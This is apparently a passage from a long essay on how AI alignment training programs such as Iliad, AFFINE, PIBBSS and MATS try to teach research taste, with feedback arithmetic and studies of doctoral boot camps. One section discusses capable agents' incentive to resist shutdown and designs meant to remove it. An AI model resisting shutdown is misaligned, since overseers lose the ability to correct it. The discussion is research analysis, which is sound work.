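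The theorem's relevance to alignment is disputed. One critic accepts the theorem but denies that an agent must prove another's reasoning sound before trusting it. People trust calculators and colleagues because of their track record, and today's AI systems don't choose actions by searching for proofs. A defender could answer that the proof-based system is a deliberately simple model, and that researchers who can't explain trust in a simple case shouldn't expect to understand it in a complicated one. Logicians have also proposed axioms for belief that avoid the obstacle. Students could verify that they avoid it and still not know whether the axioms describe any AI system that someone might build.

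A course can cover both sides of this dispute, but instructors can't settle it with a solution sheet. Students can learn the existing objections and still be unable to tell which would matter for a new theorem.

### A gap in the notes

When Iliad released its materials, a commenter objected to how the notes presented coherence arguments, which are meant to show that capable agents must have consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has C, a trader can offer it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, charging a small fee each time. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is offered, and ends up with C again but less money. According to the notes, any agent that reliably avoids such losses "must behave as if it has consistent preferences representable by a utility function". A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers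 for options the agent prefers.

The commenter had written an earlier post criticizing this kind of argument and was surprised that the notes didn't mention it. The criticism is that the trading example only rules out preferences that go around in a circle. A utility function also requires complete preferences, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Suppose that an agent prefers A to A⁻, which is A minus one dollar, but has no preference between B and either of them. A utility function *u* would need

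*u*(A) = *u*(B) = *u*(A⁻), but also *u*(A) > *u*(A⁻),

which is impossible. A trader could try to exploit the agent by getting it to swap A for B and then B for A⁻. But the agent can protect itself by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. After giving up A, it refuses A⁻. It avoids the loss without having the complete preferences that the notes said it needed.

This gap matters for safety because some researchers hope to build AI systems that have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. A student who believed the notes might dismiss this idea, thinking that any capable agent must have complete preferences.

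Another person replied that the point was true and important. They thought people found the conclusion convincing because its assumptions fit many real tasks, such as maximizing profit. They asked for concrete examples of agents with incomplete preferences that would do such tasks well and still let people shut them down. Iliad had said it would keep revising the modules, but it doesn't seem to have announced a correction to this passage.

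Another module in the notes provides some balance by examining what happens when students drop each of the assumptions behind utility functions, and by distinguishing those results from stronger claims about coherence. The notes also present the disputed passage as a starting point, so its author may have simplified on purpose. Still, a student could have done the exercises correctly and come away believing the stronger claim.

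Iliad could easily turn the criticism into an exercise, with the agent that refuses A⁻ as the solution. Once somebody has used good conceptual judgment, course authors can write down the results. Students who do the exercise will know about one missing assumption, but they may not notice the next one, because nobody will have told them there is anything to find.

### Feedback on the Intensive

Iliad reported that participants in the April round generally liked the course and would recommend it, and that most thought a similar experience would be hard to find elsewhere. Some criticized the inconsistent quality of the teaching or the choice of topics. Iliad gave no average ratings or before-and-after comparison of skills, so there is less evidence of learning here than for ARENA. One commenter put the course materials on a reading list for a fellowship run by Dovetail, an agent foundations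 research group, and reported that people there really liked them.

Iliad scheduled further rounds for June, August, September, October and November, but doesn't seem to have published results from any of them. Comparing the rounds would be difficult anyway. A member of the team told one prospective applicant that undergraduate calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have been enough in April, but expected admission to become more competitive. For the later programs, Iliad selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. If later graduates do better research, the reason could be better notes, stronger students or both.

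### A month at the whiteboard

AFFINE, a residential seminar held in 2026, brought together thirty people for a month to think about the hardest parts of the alignment problem. It asked them not to do experiments or anything else they could make significant progress on in a month. Its organizers think that alignment researchers still lack a satisfactory statement of the core problem. They argue that funders and training programs reward visible output within months, so newcomers adopt somebody else's framing too early and solve the problems that fit it. They also expect AI systems to get better at solving well-specified problems faster than at finding the right questions, which would make people who can find those questions more valuable.

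AFFINE said it didn't rely on mentors because there are too few good ones and because working under one doesn't encourage the independence people need to find a new direction. Participants instead taught each other, using an app to list topics they were willing to explain and to book sessions with one another. The organizers thought that teaching an idea forces people to reorganize their understanding of it, and that participants got most of their expertise from each other.

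The first of these reasons seems right, since good feedback on conceptual work is hard to give to many people. *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program* is an organizer's account of another attempt to get newcomers working on the hard part of alignment. The program promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, but the organizer found this difficult to delegate. There were 298 sign-ups but only about 15 participants, mainly because the program started late and was disorganized.

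AFFINE did not assign each participant to one mentor and one project, but it is still a weak test of learning without mentors. It lists 19 mentors, including well-known theorists such as Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who gave talks, workshops and individual advice. Some stayed for only part of the month, but few research programs have that many experts for thirty people.

Participants rated their likelihood of recommending AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They put its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8.0 and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. These are good scores, but the organizers said the numbers don't matter. A rating of 8.6 shows participants thought their view of the problem had changed a lot, but someone who had enthusiastically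 adopted a mistaken view might give the same rating.

AFFINE's main aim was for participants to think freely, without worrying about what they would have to show for it. At first, participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. Telling them the goal directly helped. The organizers believed they eventually achieved their aim, though they admitted that they can't measure it. As a sign of success, they pointed to how many whiteboards people filled and refilled, but that doesn't show whether the ideas were good.

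A program that asks for no output will have little evidence that it works. AFFINE could look at what participants write a year or two later without putting pressure on them during the month.

AFFINE wants future seminars to have less scheduled activity and more time at the whiteboard. But it also wants them to begin with a curriculum on the hard problems and the obvious flaws in current models, include workshops on proposing and attacking ideas, and give each participant a mentor as a point of contact. After Refine, Shimi had recommended a similar start. Both programs tried to protect newcomers from established ways of thinking, and the organizers of both concluded that newcomers need to learn more of the existing thinking first.

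### Theory with a mentor

PIBBSS, now called PrincInt, brings researchers from other fields into alignment and gives each a mentor. For its first fellowship, in summer 2022, it matched 20 fellows with 14 mentors for 12 weeks. The fellows came from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy, physics and evolutionary biology. Before starting, they spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk.

PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of its 20 participants made interesting progress on promising research. Eight of the ten mentors who completed a survey thought mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six thought it was better. These judgments come from people with a stake in the program, and "interesting progress" is a much lower standard than Refine's.

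About half of the projects studied the foundations of intelligent systems, including agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds, and about half of these gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply ideas from other sciences to present-day machine learning had more trouble. Those that did well strongly tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning, and PIBBSS thought it had taught too little machine learning.

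PIBBSS suggested that a decision theorist or neuroscientist can start on foundational questions with the vocabulary they already have. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about neural networks first has to build a new vocabulary, which requires knowing both subjects. A course could teach some of the missing machine learning. But PIBBSS also called the benefits of foundational work for alignment mostly indirect. Fellows may have progressed more easily on foundational questions partly because it is harder to tell whether an idea there is useful.

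PIBBSS was fairly happy with the research its 2022 fellows did, but said they wrote up too little of it for others to read during the fellowship, partly because academics preferred to wait until they had a full paper. Fellows with little research experience also struggled and would have liked more structure.

The 2024 cohort had more senior researchers and produced more work that was ready to publish. PIBBSS reports that six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them 7 out of 10 or higher. Seniority seems a likely reason for the improvement, although PIBBSS had also moved the fellowship to a shared office in London and hired a program director.

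One of the 2024 projects shows the difference between learning a theory and adding to it. Singular learning theory includes a formula, due to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, for the free energy of a solution that a learning system might find. In simplified form, it is

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of data points, *L* is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. The learner favors solutions with low *F*. Suppose that a simple solution has *L* = 0.10 and λ = 5, while a complicated one has *L* = 0.09 and λ = 50. A student can calculate that the learner will favor the simple solution until it has about 49,000 data points, and then switch. The Iliad Intensive covers the formula, and a calculation like this has one right answer.

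Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, spent the fellowship deriving terms that this approximation leaves out. There was no answer key, but other mathematicians can check the derivation. PIBBSS thought Liokumovich might not have moved into this research without the fellowship. The fellowship seems mostly to have given an accomplished mathematician a suitable problem, since three months is too short to learn to do such derivations.

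Iliad now runs a mentored fellowship with PrincInt alongside the Intensive. A member of the Iliad team says applicants have little chance of getting in without substantial research experience in a mathematical field or a strong performance in the Intensive. The autumn cohort finished on December 4, 2026, and Iliad (2026) announced three more cohorts to start before the end of the year. It doesn't seem to have published outcomes for any of them. PrincInt lists Anthropic, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute among the destinations of past PIBBSS fellows, but gives no numbers.

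### Wentworth's exercises without solutions

*Most People Start With the Same Few Bad Ideas*, by John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who mentored at MATS in 2022, gives one of the few numerical estimates of progress in conceptual research. Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers with a machine learning background first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. The MATS training seemed to have saved the median participant about three of those years.

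Wentworth called this estimate very tentative and subjective. It meant that participants' project ideas seemed about as good as those of people with three more years of experience. MATS displays a similar testimonial from Thomas Larsen, a member of Wentworth's summer 2022 stream, who said he had learned about alignment more than three times as fast as when studying alone. But MATS chose that testimonial, and Larsen had previously been studying one mathematical theory without a view on which parts of alignment were important.

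The estimate also depends on which ideas Wentworth considers bad. These include training one AI to point out problems in another AI's plan, which is close to what researchers on debate and oversight are trying to do. One commenter replied that such proposals are reasonable research topics that newcomers mistake for complete solutions. If participants learned to reject these proposals, Wentworth would see the participants as more mature, while a debate researcher might think they had picked up a prejudice.

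Wentworth knew that participants might defer to him too much, so he gave them little direct feedback on their ideas. They mostly looked for flaws in their own and each other's plans. In one demanding exercise, they learned to predict Wentworth's objections by building a "John model", which they were supposed to keep separate from their own views. Wentworth thought this had worked, because in several conversations a participant had correctly predicted his objection without agreeing with it. Another commenter still suspected that alignment research had suffered from too many people imitating the worldview of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders.

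Although SERI MATS was a fellowship that matched participants with mentors, John Wentworth's training there looked a lot like a course. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account, describes six weeks of online workshops in late 2022, held four days a week and usually lasting an hour. In one exercise, participants listed proposals for aligning AI while others tried to break them. In another, they read summaries of experiments and looked for ways the researchers might not have measured what they thought they had. They also compared alignment proposals with familiar institutions, such as debate with jury trials. The participant published the exercises so that others could try them.

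Unlike ARENA's exercises, most of these had no known solution. In one with a clear result, participants predicted where a metal ball would land after rolling off a ramp, and Wentworth tested each guess by releasing the ball. In most of the others, participants had to rely on each other or on Wentworth to judge whether an answer was good.

The theory week showed most clearly where people got stuck. Participants first tried to give a mathematical definition of a boundary, such as the one between an agent and its surroundings. According to the account, this was surprisingly easy to make progress on, although nobody thought they had found the right definition. A few days later, participants had to state a conjecture about such concepts and try to prove it. In a comment on the account, Wentworth said that many had turned an intuitive concept into mathematics but never said what followed from it,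 so "they didn't have an actual claim".

For example, someone might define a person's boundary as the set of variables that carry all influence between the person's mind and the outside world. This definition can be vague but not false, so there is nothing to test until they make a claim with it. They might conjecture that an AI system can't manipulate a person if it affects their mind only through this boundary. A persuasive lie is a counterexample, because it reaches the mind through the eyes or ears, which are part of the boundary. The definition may still be useful, but it doesn't capture what the author wanted to protect.

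Wentworth blamed the workshop's instructions, in which he had not emphasized that a conjecture has two parts, the properties participants assume and the properties they derive from them. He had not emphasized this because people in earlier workshops, whom he had selected differently, had needed other kinds of help. This one-sentence advice would be easy to add to a curriculum, but Wentworth realized that participants needed it only after watching them fail.

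### From learning a theory to judging one

Written exercises with solutions work well for learning an existing theory, at least for people who already know the mathematics, because someone else has already chosen the definitions and decided which results are worth proving. To judge a theory, students have to question those choices and often have to notice an unstated assumption, such as that preferences are complete. They can practice general methods, such as looking for a case that satisfies a definition but lacks what the definition was meant to capture. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who practice on old arguments get better at finding flaws in new ones.

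Iliad already has good material for such a test. It could give the original coherence passage to students who have never seen the criticism, some before the course and some after it, and count how many notice the missing assumption. The course would have to leave out that criticism and use other arguments for practice. A single passage would prove little, so Iliad could assemble a dozen with flaws that experts on both sides of a dispute accept. If graduates of the Intensive did no better than new students, but graduates of a mentored fellowship with similar mathematical ability did better, that would be much better evidence for mentoring than anything these programs have published.

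The ability to originate a theory is harder to test. A researcher has to come up with something worth judging, keep working on it for years and persuade others to take it seriously. Experts also disagree about which agendas are promising, so they may not agree on who has succeeded. Even if they agreed, successes would be rare. Suppose 5% of talented newcomers eventually start a useful agenda, and an excellent program could double this to 10%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a study would need more than 400 people in each group, with and without the program. Refine, AFFINE, the first Intensive and the 2022 and 2024 PIBBSS fellowships had 83 participants between them.

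## How experienced researchers say taste is learned

Programs this small can't settle how people acquire research taste, so most of what the field believes about it comes from researchers who have trained others. Neel Nanda gave one of the most detailed accounts in 2025. Nanda thinks talent plays a part but people mostly learn taste, and they learn it slowly because they get so little feedback. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts with poor settings and improves as it sees more examples. Each example is a decision followed by some sign of whether it was good. Someone who designs an experiment may see the results within hours or days, while someone who picks a research problem may wait months to learn whether it was worthwhile. This suggests that people learn to design experiments much sooner than they learn to choose problems.

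Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, had already given a similar explanation in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). He used "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems, and thought researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on it each year because testing an idea often takes months.

Some parts of taste can be learned without this slow process. Nanda divides taste into intuition, conceptual understanding, a picture of what matters in the field, and the conviction to carry on after setbacks. Conceptual understanding includes knowing which technique suits which question. Nanda thinks that conceptual understanding and the picture of the field are much easier to learn than intuition, because people can get them from papers, teaching materials and conversations with experts. Conviction depends more on personality, and people usually become confident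 in their intuitions well before those intuitions are reliable. If Nanda is right, a course could teach a good share of taste in this broad sense, and people would need experience mainly to develop intuition.

### Counting decisions

A rough calculation shows how much the amount of feedback could differ. Suppose that a researcher works five days a week, designs one experiment at a time and learns within a day whether the design was any good. The researcher also works on one problem at a time and learns after six months whether it was a good choice. If each piece of feedback takes time *d* to arrive, the number that arrive over a period *T* is

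*n* = *T* / *d*,

rounded down.

| Period | Feedback on experiments (*d* = 1 working day) | Feedback on problems (*d* = 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-week course | 25 | 0 |
| Three-month fellowship (12 weeks) | 60 | 0 |
| Two years of research (100 working weeks) | 500 | 4 |

The figure of 25 is too high for a course like ARENA, whose notebooks specify most of the experiments until the project week. Before then, participants get plenty of feedback on whether they carried out someone else's design correctly. Only about five days of the course would give them practice at choosing what to run. Even a fellow who stays at MATS for a 6-to-12-month extension would see the outcome of only one or two problems.

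Real research is less tidy than this. A fellow may discover in the third week that a project is hopeless, and some decisions, such as whether to pursue an anomaly, take a week or two to show results. An experiment also teaches less when its result is ambiguous. But 500 is so much larger than 4 that the assumptions could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion. If people learned after two months whether a problem was good, they would still get only 12 pieces of feedback in two years.

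AI coding agents may widen the gap. If an agent can finish a day's experiment in two hours, a researcher can test several designs a day. Projects would also finish sooner, but researchers would still have to wait just as long to see whether others find the result useful.

Nanda's advice to newcomers follows from the same reasoning. In a September 2025 guide to learning interpretability, Nanda suggests spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. Nanda also advises people who can't yet choose a good problem to take one from a mentor or extend a published paper. Someone who spends three days on each project could finish six in four weeks, which is more than the two-year researcher in the table. However, each project shows only whether a question was good for three days of work, and the same question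 may be a poor subject for a year.

### Borrowing a mentor's judgment

A mentor can judge an idea in minutes, before anyone tries it. Nanda calls mentors perhaps the biggest accelerator of taste and compares their verdicts to labeled training data, in contrast to the slow trial and error of doing research alone. Olah suggests that researchers list their ideas, have a mentor they respect rate each one from 1 to 10, and then discuss the ones where they still disagree after some reflection.

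MATS fellows have enough contact with their mentors to get regular verdicts on their research ideas. Alex Turner, for example, meets each fellow in the Team Shard stream for about 45 minutes a week, in addition to a weekly team lunch. A fellow who spent 15 of those minutes each week getting verdicts on three ideas would have 36 verdicts after 12 weeks, compared with four after two years of working alone.

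A fellow who only asks which experiment to run will probably get a better project, but may not learn to choose experiments. Nanda therefore advises people to predict the mentor's answer and reasoning before asking. When the prediction is wrong, they should find out which consideration they missed, then put the mentor's reasoning into their own words and ask what is still missing. John Wentworth's participants similarly learned to predict his objections.

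Nobody seems to have published a record of such predictions, although it would be easy to keep one. Suppose a fellow matched their mentor's answer on 50% of the first 18 predictions and 80% of the last 18. The standard error of the difference would be about 15 points, so one fellow's 30-point improvement could just about be luck. With 20 fellows it would be about 3 points, and the same average improvement would be very convincing evidence that the fellows had learned to think like their mentors. How valuable that is depends on how good the mentors' judgment is.

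### Practicing without a mentor

Reading papers can also avoid the delay, because someone else has already done the six months of work. Nanda recommends that readers predict a paper's methods, results and limitations before looking at them, and try to work out why the researchers made their choices. A reader could do this with several papers in a day, without a mentor or a computing budget.

The drawback is that journals and conferences mostly publish projects that worked. A reader who always predicts success will usually be right and will learn little about recognizing a bad idea. The researchers' choices may not have been good either. Nanda warns that newcomers often assume everything in a paper was done for a principled reason, when even great papers contain makeshift choices and mistakes. A file of abandoned projects, with notes on what people expected at the start and why they stopped,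 would be much better practice material than published papers. Researchers could compile one before they leave a research agenda.

Olah also recommends watching what happens when other people try ideas you have had. Researchers who brainstorm a lot have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue, so other groups will eventually test some of the rest. Learning this way requires a dated list of ideas and expected results, and a field where people are still testing ideas. If everyone working on an agenda had left, a newcomer could compare their ideas with old papers but would get no new results except their own.

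Another of Olah's exercises is to ask researchers why they work on their problems and how they see the bigger picture. Preetum Nakkiran, a machine learning researcher whom Olah quotes, finds these goals more interesting and important than what people usually discuss, and says that papers almost never contain them. This is relational tacit knowledge, since researchers can explain their goals when asked. Olah suggests publishing the best of these interviews, which would let readers learn from them, though not ask follow-up questions.

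Anyone with access to a library can do the remaining two. One is to read about why some scientists pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored, and the other is to work out where one's own research community might be wrong. Both seem worthwhile, but neither gives readers much feedback on whether they drew the right lesson. The same is true of many tips that other people sent Olah, such as imagining that another group has published your planned paper and asking whether you would be excited to read it. Olah noted that many of these tips were ways to use taste rather than build it.

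Reading also can't replace doing some research. Olah has seen people try to find the perfect problem before they know the area well enough to recognize one, and suggests they help with someone else's project first. This gives them experience without committing them to a problem for years.

A language model might now take the mentor's place in some exercises. Nanda's 2025 guide recommends asking a model to criticize your explanation of a technique while pretending somebody else wrote it, which makes flattery less likely. Nanda thought at the time that models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts. Models have improved a lot since, and the applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI on its taste test scored as well as the best group. If models judge research ideas well, people studying alone could get hundreds of good verdicts a week. But nobody seems to have tested whether practicing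 with a model's verdicts improves people's own choices.

### When the mentor is wrong

The machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy objected to relying on mentors at all. In Szegedy's experience, most mistakes came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors, and most successes came from ideas that everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. The computer scientist Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers, who have their own agendas and ways of thinking, but admitted that the same reasoning could be used to reject this advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to give advice about it. Olah also suspected that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

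How much a mistaken mentor matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a fellow wants to know how promising a certain type of project is on a 10-point scale. The outcome of any one project is a noisy guide, typically off by σ = 2 points. A mentor's verdicts are equally noisy, and this mentor also has a bias of *b* = 1, meaning that they rate all such projects a point too high. After *n* verdicts, the typical error of the average is

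√(*b*² + σ²/*n*).

With 36 verdicts, the error is √(1 + 4/36) ≈ 1.05. With four project outcomes, which have no bias, it is √(4/4) = 1. The fellow learns about as much in three months from a slightly biased mentor as in two years alone. More project outcomes would reduce the error further, but more verdicts from the same mentor would never bring it below 1. If the mentor's bias is two points instead of one, the fellow learns only about as much from all 36 verdicts as from a single project.

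A good mentor is therefore most useful early on, when the fellow has seen almost no outcomes. Later, a fellow would gain more from asking someone with a different bias than from asking the same person again. This is a good reason to do Olah's exercise of stating the strongest version of a rival school's view, and for mentored fellowships to expose fellows to more than one mentor.

At the rates in the table, a mentor with ten years of research experience would have feedback on 2,500 experiments but only 20 problems of their own. Some have seen many more problems through the people they supervise. Still, a mentor's judgment will usually be least reliable on the choice of problem, which is where fellows most need help. Nanda made a related argument in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, writing that efficient coding and quick iteration are crucial to research but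 have little to do with strategic thinking, except by building intuitions. Nanda added that people's opinions on strategy often reflect those of the people they talk to most.

### What mentors are in a position to know

Experienced mentors have watched many people learn, so their accounts are worth taking seriously. They see which decisions newcomers get wrong and how long the mistakes last. But they don't know how the same people would have developed without a mentor, and anyone who spends two years on research will probably improve. Most of the people they supervise have also passed a demanding selection process. Olah called the exercises a rough note and said only that they seemed to have helped Olah and the occasional person Olah had mentored or managed.

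Nanda and Olah agree on a lot, but both work on interpretability, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people in unrelated fields would be. Their advice may also suit interpretability unusually well, because experiments there are quick and need few resources. A theorist can't test whether definitions are good by doing a throwaway project every three days.

A three-month fellow can't have learned much about problem selection from seeing their own choices succeed or fail, because most of those outcomes haven't happened yet. This part of the feedback account follows from timing alone, but the claim that a mentor's opinion is a good substitute depends on testimony and is much less certain.

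### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed people across the field about what kinds of researchers they need. In winter and spring 2024, it held 31 interviews with senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and others. It distinguished three types: "connectors", whose original ideas can start new agendas; "iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects well.

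Connectors seemed the hardest to develop. Interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments were not enough, and that connectors also sharpened their ideas by regularly debating them with a network of other people. Those people have little time, and the newcomer may not produce anything useful for years. Connectors were also hard to recognize in advance. A few interviewees thought general intelligence or a coding test would identify them, but most trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

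MATS favored iterators, partly because employers wanted them and partly because it expected that, with enough experience, they would often do well in roles that call for a connector. This assumes that good judgment about experiments eventually leads to good judgment about problems. Nanda's broad definition of taste rests on a similar belief, that getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the others. This may well be true, but neither Nanda nor MATS has shown it, and Nanda's argument about strategic thinking suggests it has limits.

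Few organizations in 2024 wanted to hire connectors, but that doesn't mean the field has enough of them. One reader compared the question to asking companies how many chief executives they want. Many small organizations exist to pursue one founder's idea and have little use for a second founder.

In late 2025, MATS held another 23 interviews, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman, who conducted them all, described taste as perhaps the most "essential and elusive" skill to cultivate. He defined it as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Most technical organizations now expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day running of experiments.

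Organizations also complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell truly independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Suppose that a mentor makes good choices 80% of the time, one fellow would do so 75% of the time alone, and another only half the time. If both fellows take every important decision to the mentor, their projects will look about equally good. Even if they worked alone, three months might include only six such decisions, and the fellow who is right half the time would get at least four of them right with probability

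(15 + 6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.34.

An employer would therefore often mistake this fellow for the better one.

One of the more credible findings from the interviews is that employers can't tell after three months whether a fellow has taste. It is credible because hiring managers have to make this judgment and know when they have got it wrong. The finding doesn't show whether fellows acquire taste, but if employers with a strong interest in the answer can't tell, counting fellows' papers won't reveal it either.

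Some organizations wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. MATS called this paradoxical, but the roughly 20 days of experiments in a four-week trial could be enough to see how someone works and whether they suit the team. The trial would be too short to see whether they can choose a problem.

Others wanted mentors to give each fellow a standardized evaluation of their taste, execution speed, communication, independence and other qualities. Employers already trust references from known safety researchers far more than ordinary academic ones. But mentors' existing ratings of four qualities tend to rise and fall together, so a separate score for taste might mostly repeat the mentor's overall opinion. A record of which decisions the fellow made without help and how they turned out would be more useful.

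Teichman called the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it rarely gives the number of people who held a view. MATS wrote both reports and runs fellowships, so it has a stake in the findings. That is a reason for some caution, although the complaint about three-month projects reflects poorly on MATS.

### Learning taste on the job

Whether fellowships need to teach taste at all came up in November 2025 in the comments on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, had argued that the field should give more status to people who start organizations. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He thought half of the participants could not really explain at the end of the program why AI might be an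 existential risk.

Kidd thought this was incorrect and pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. These measure technical ability more than taste, and the average ratings in MATS's later analyses barely changed. A participant in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programs said the later cohort had fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones. The participant added that most were very concerned about existential risk, although a few seemed never to have thought about it.

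Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution, and saw this as an advantage. According to Kidd, most of the technical mentors whom Habryka respects also look mainly for research ability and think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. This is Kidd's impression of other people's views, and Kidd didn't say how many mentors had told MATS this.

Habryka accepted that people can often learn taste on the job, so the two disagreed more about whom to admit than about learning. Habryka was very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk, and also thought that many MATS mentors doing good research didn't necessarily know what was most important for the field. If so, a fellow could spend years learning on the job and become very good at choosing experiments, but still be working on the wrong project.

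Another commenter, Jeremy, argued that this had already happened, saying that MATS had removed nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors in particular, and that MATS relies on a committee of experts to select mentors. Jeremy conceded that the comment had been harsh and had offered no argument, and praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but still thought that most of the field was choosing the wrong problems. A committee of experts can't resolve that kind of disagreement, because Jeremy's complaint is about the experts' taste.

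Another objection, from a MATS mentor, was that fellows' careers benefit most from work others can easily assess, even if their mentors would prefer them to think. The mentor found most of the projects at a recent poster session rather shallow. In 2017 the mentor had spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, producing only a few blog posts, and believed this had encouraged deeper thinking later, so they selected fellows who would be happy to do the same. An applicant with no technical background said that mentors willing to supervise such work were very hard to find.

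There are some exceptions. Richard Ngo, who runs a MATS stream on theories of agency, gives fellows a lot of freedom and asks only that they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. AFFINE went further and asked for no output.

It isn't clear how strong the pressure to produce results is. One commenter suspected that fellows neglect strategy discussions because they have to compete for extension funding. But Kidd replied that most fellows get an extension, and MATS reports that in recent cohorts it has accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for one. The employers in the 2025 interviews valued direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, more than publications. Fellows may therefore overestimate how much a paper will help them, though a mentor will find it easier to recommend someone who has finished something.

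Learning "on the job" could also mean very different things. Nanda warned in the same discussion that founders constantly have to make hard judgments with no mentor to defer to and often no clear feedback when they are wrong. Kidd replied that people learn to found organizations the same way they learn to do research, best through practice. He noted that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. Nanda's success is encouraging, but MATS would be less likely to mention a mentor who had failed to improve.

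A junior researcher on an experienced team is better placed to learn taste than a founder, because colleagues can keep judging their ideas while they wait for their own projects to succeed or fail. In an earlier comment, Kidd said that researchers take a long time to train and often need an apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer" from a small group of mentors. Leon Lang, who took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and was later in the last year of a doctorate, said that MATS mentors often meet their fellows weekly, as a doctoral supervisor might, but only for a limited time. Lang thought that the years of mentorship in a doctorate are probably often necessary for good taste.

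## Studies of research training in other sciences

Lang's claim about doctorates is easier to examine than most claims about alignment training, because researchers in other fields have followed doctoral students for years and compared those who had a particular kind of training with those who didn't. Nobody assigned the students at random, but in one case a government removed some professors for reasons unrelated to their students, which is nearly as good as random assignment.

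### Boot camps for biologists

Many American doctoral programs in the life sciences offer new students a boot camp of two days to two weeks, or a summer program of four to eight weeks. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 students who began doctorates at 53 institutions in autumn 2014. Forty-eight of them had attended such a program just before or just after their first year.

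Each student submitted a research report or proposal they had written alone, once before the doctorate and again at the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists with doctorates scored each piece without knowing whose it was. They gave 0 to 3 points for each of about a dozen skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls, designing the experiment and considering alternative explanations. The two biologists' scores agreed closely. The researchers also counted publications and surveyed students about their confidence and sense of belonging. Neither ARENA nor MATS has published a blind before-and-after test of this kind.

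The boot camps made no detectable difference. Out of 115 comparisons, two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, or four after adjusting for more of the students' background, and all of them favored the students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about

115 × 0.05 ≈ 6

such results, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Earlier studies had found that participants were very satisfied with their boot camps.

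Feldon and colleagues suggest that participants mistake the intensity of a course for its effectiveness. People usually remember more when they spread their study out, but they tend to feel that concentrated study works better. Feldon and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who took a statistics course over six months did better on tests than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Learners' preference for concentrated study is a reason to be more skeptical of ARENA's survey gains, which participants report at the end of an intense month. The benefit of spreading study out also suggests that people in TARA, who study one day a week for 14 weeks, might remember more per hour of teaching than ARENA's participants in London, though nobody seems to have compared the two groups.

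The study could have missed a moderate benefit, though. With 48 participants and 246 others, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups is

√(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations, so a benefit would have to be about 0.44 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of finding it. The boot camps also taught different things. Only 22 of the 48 participants reported training in experimental design. If that training had raised their design scores by half a standard deviation, the average for all 48 would have risen by only

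0.5 × 22/48 ≈ 0.23,

and the study would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting the effect.

In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Karen Word (2017) made the same objection on behalf of Software Carpentry and Data Carpentry, which run two-day computing workshops for researchers. If one boot camp teaches statistics well and another teaches writing well, averaging their results can make both look useless. Word also noted that doctoral students go on to take full courses, which may teach the same skills to people who skipped the boot camp. A short course might therefore help someone a lot for six months and show no effect after a year. Word agreed that spreading the teaching over several weeks is better when possible.

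The Carpentries' own evidence is weaker than the study it was meant to answer. In a survey of 530 past learners, 77% said they were more confident with the tools than before their workshop, and 54% said the workshop had led them to make their analyses more reproducible. The survey had no comparison group, and researchers who want to learn programming often improve without a workshop.

ARENA lasts about as long as the summer programs, but it differs from these boot camps in covering a narrow set of technical skills and having participants practice them all day. More importantly, the study didn't measure those skills. Although 23 of the 48 participants reported training in programming, the graders didn't score code, and the confidence survey had no question about programming. The null result is therefore almost no evidence about whether a short course can teach implementation skill.

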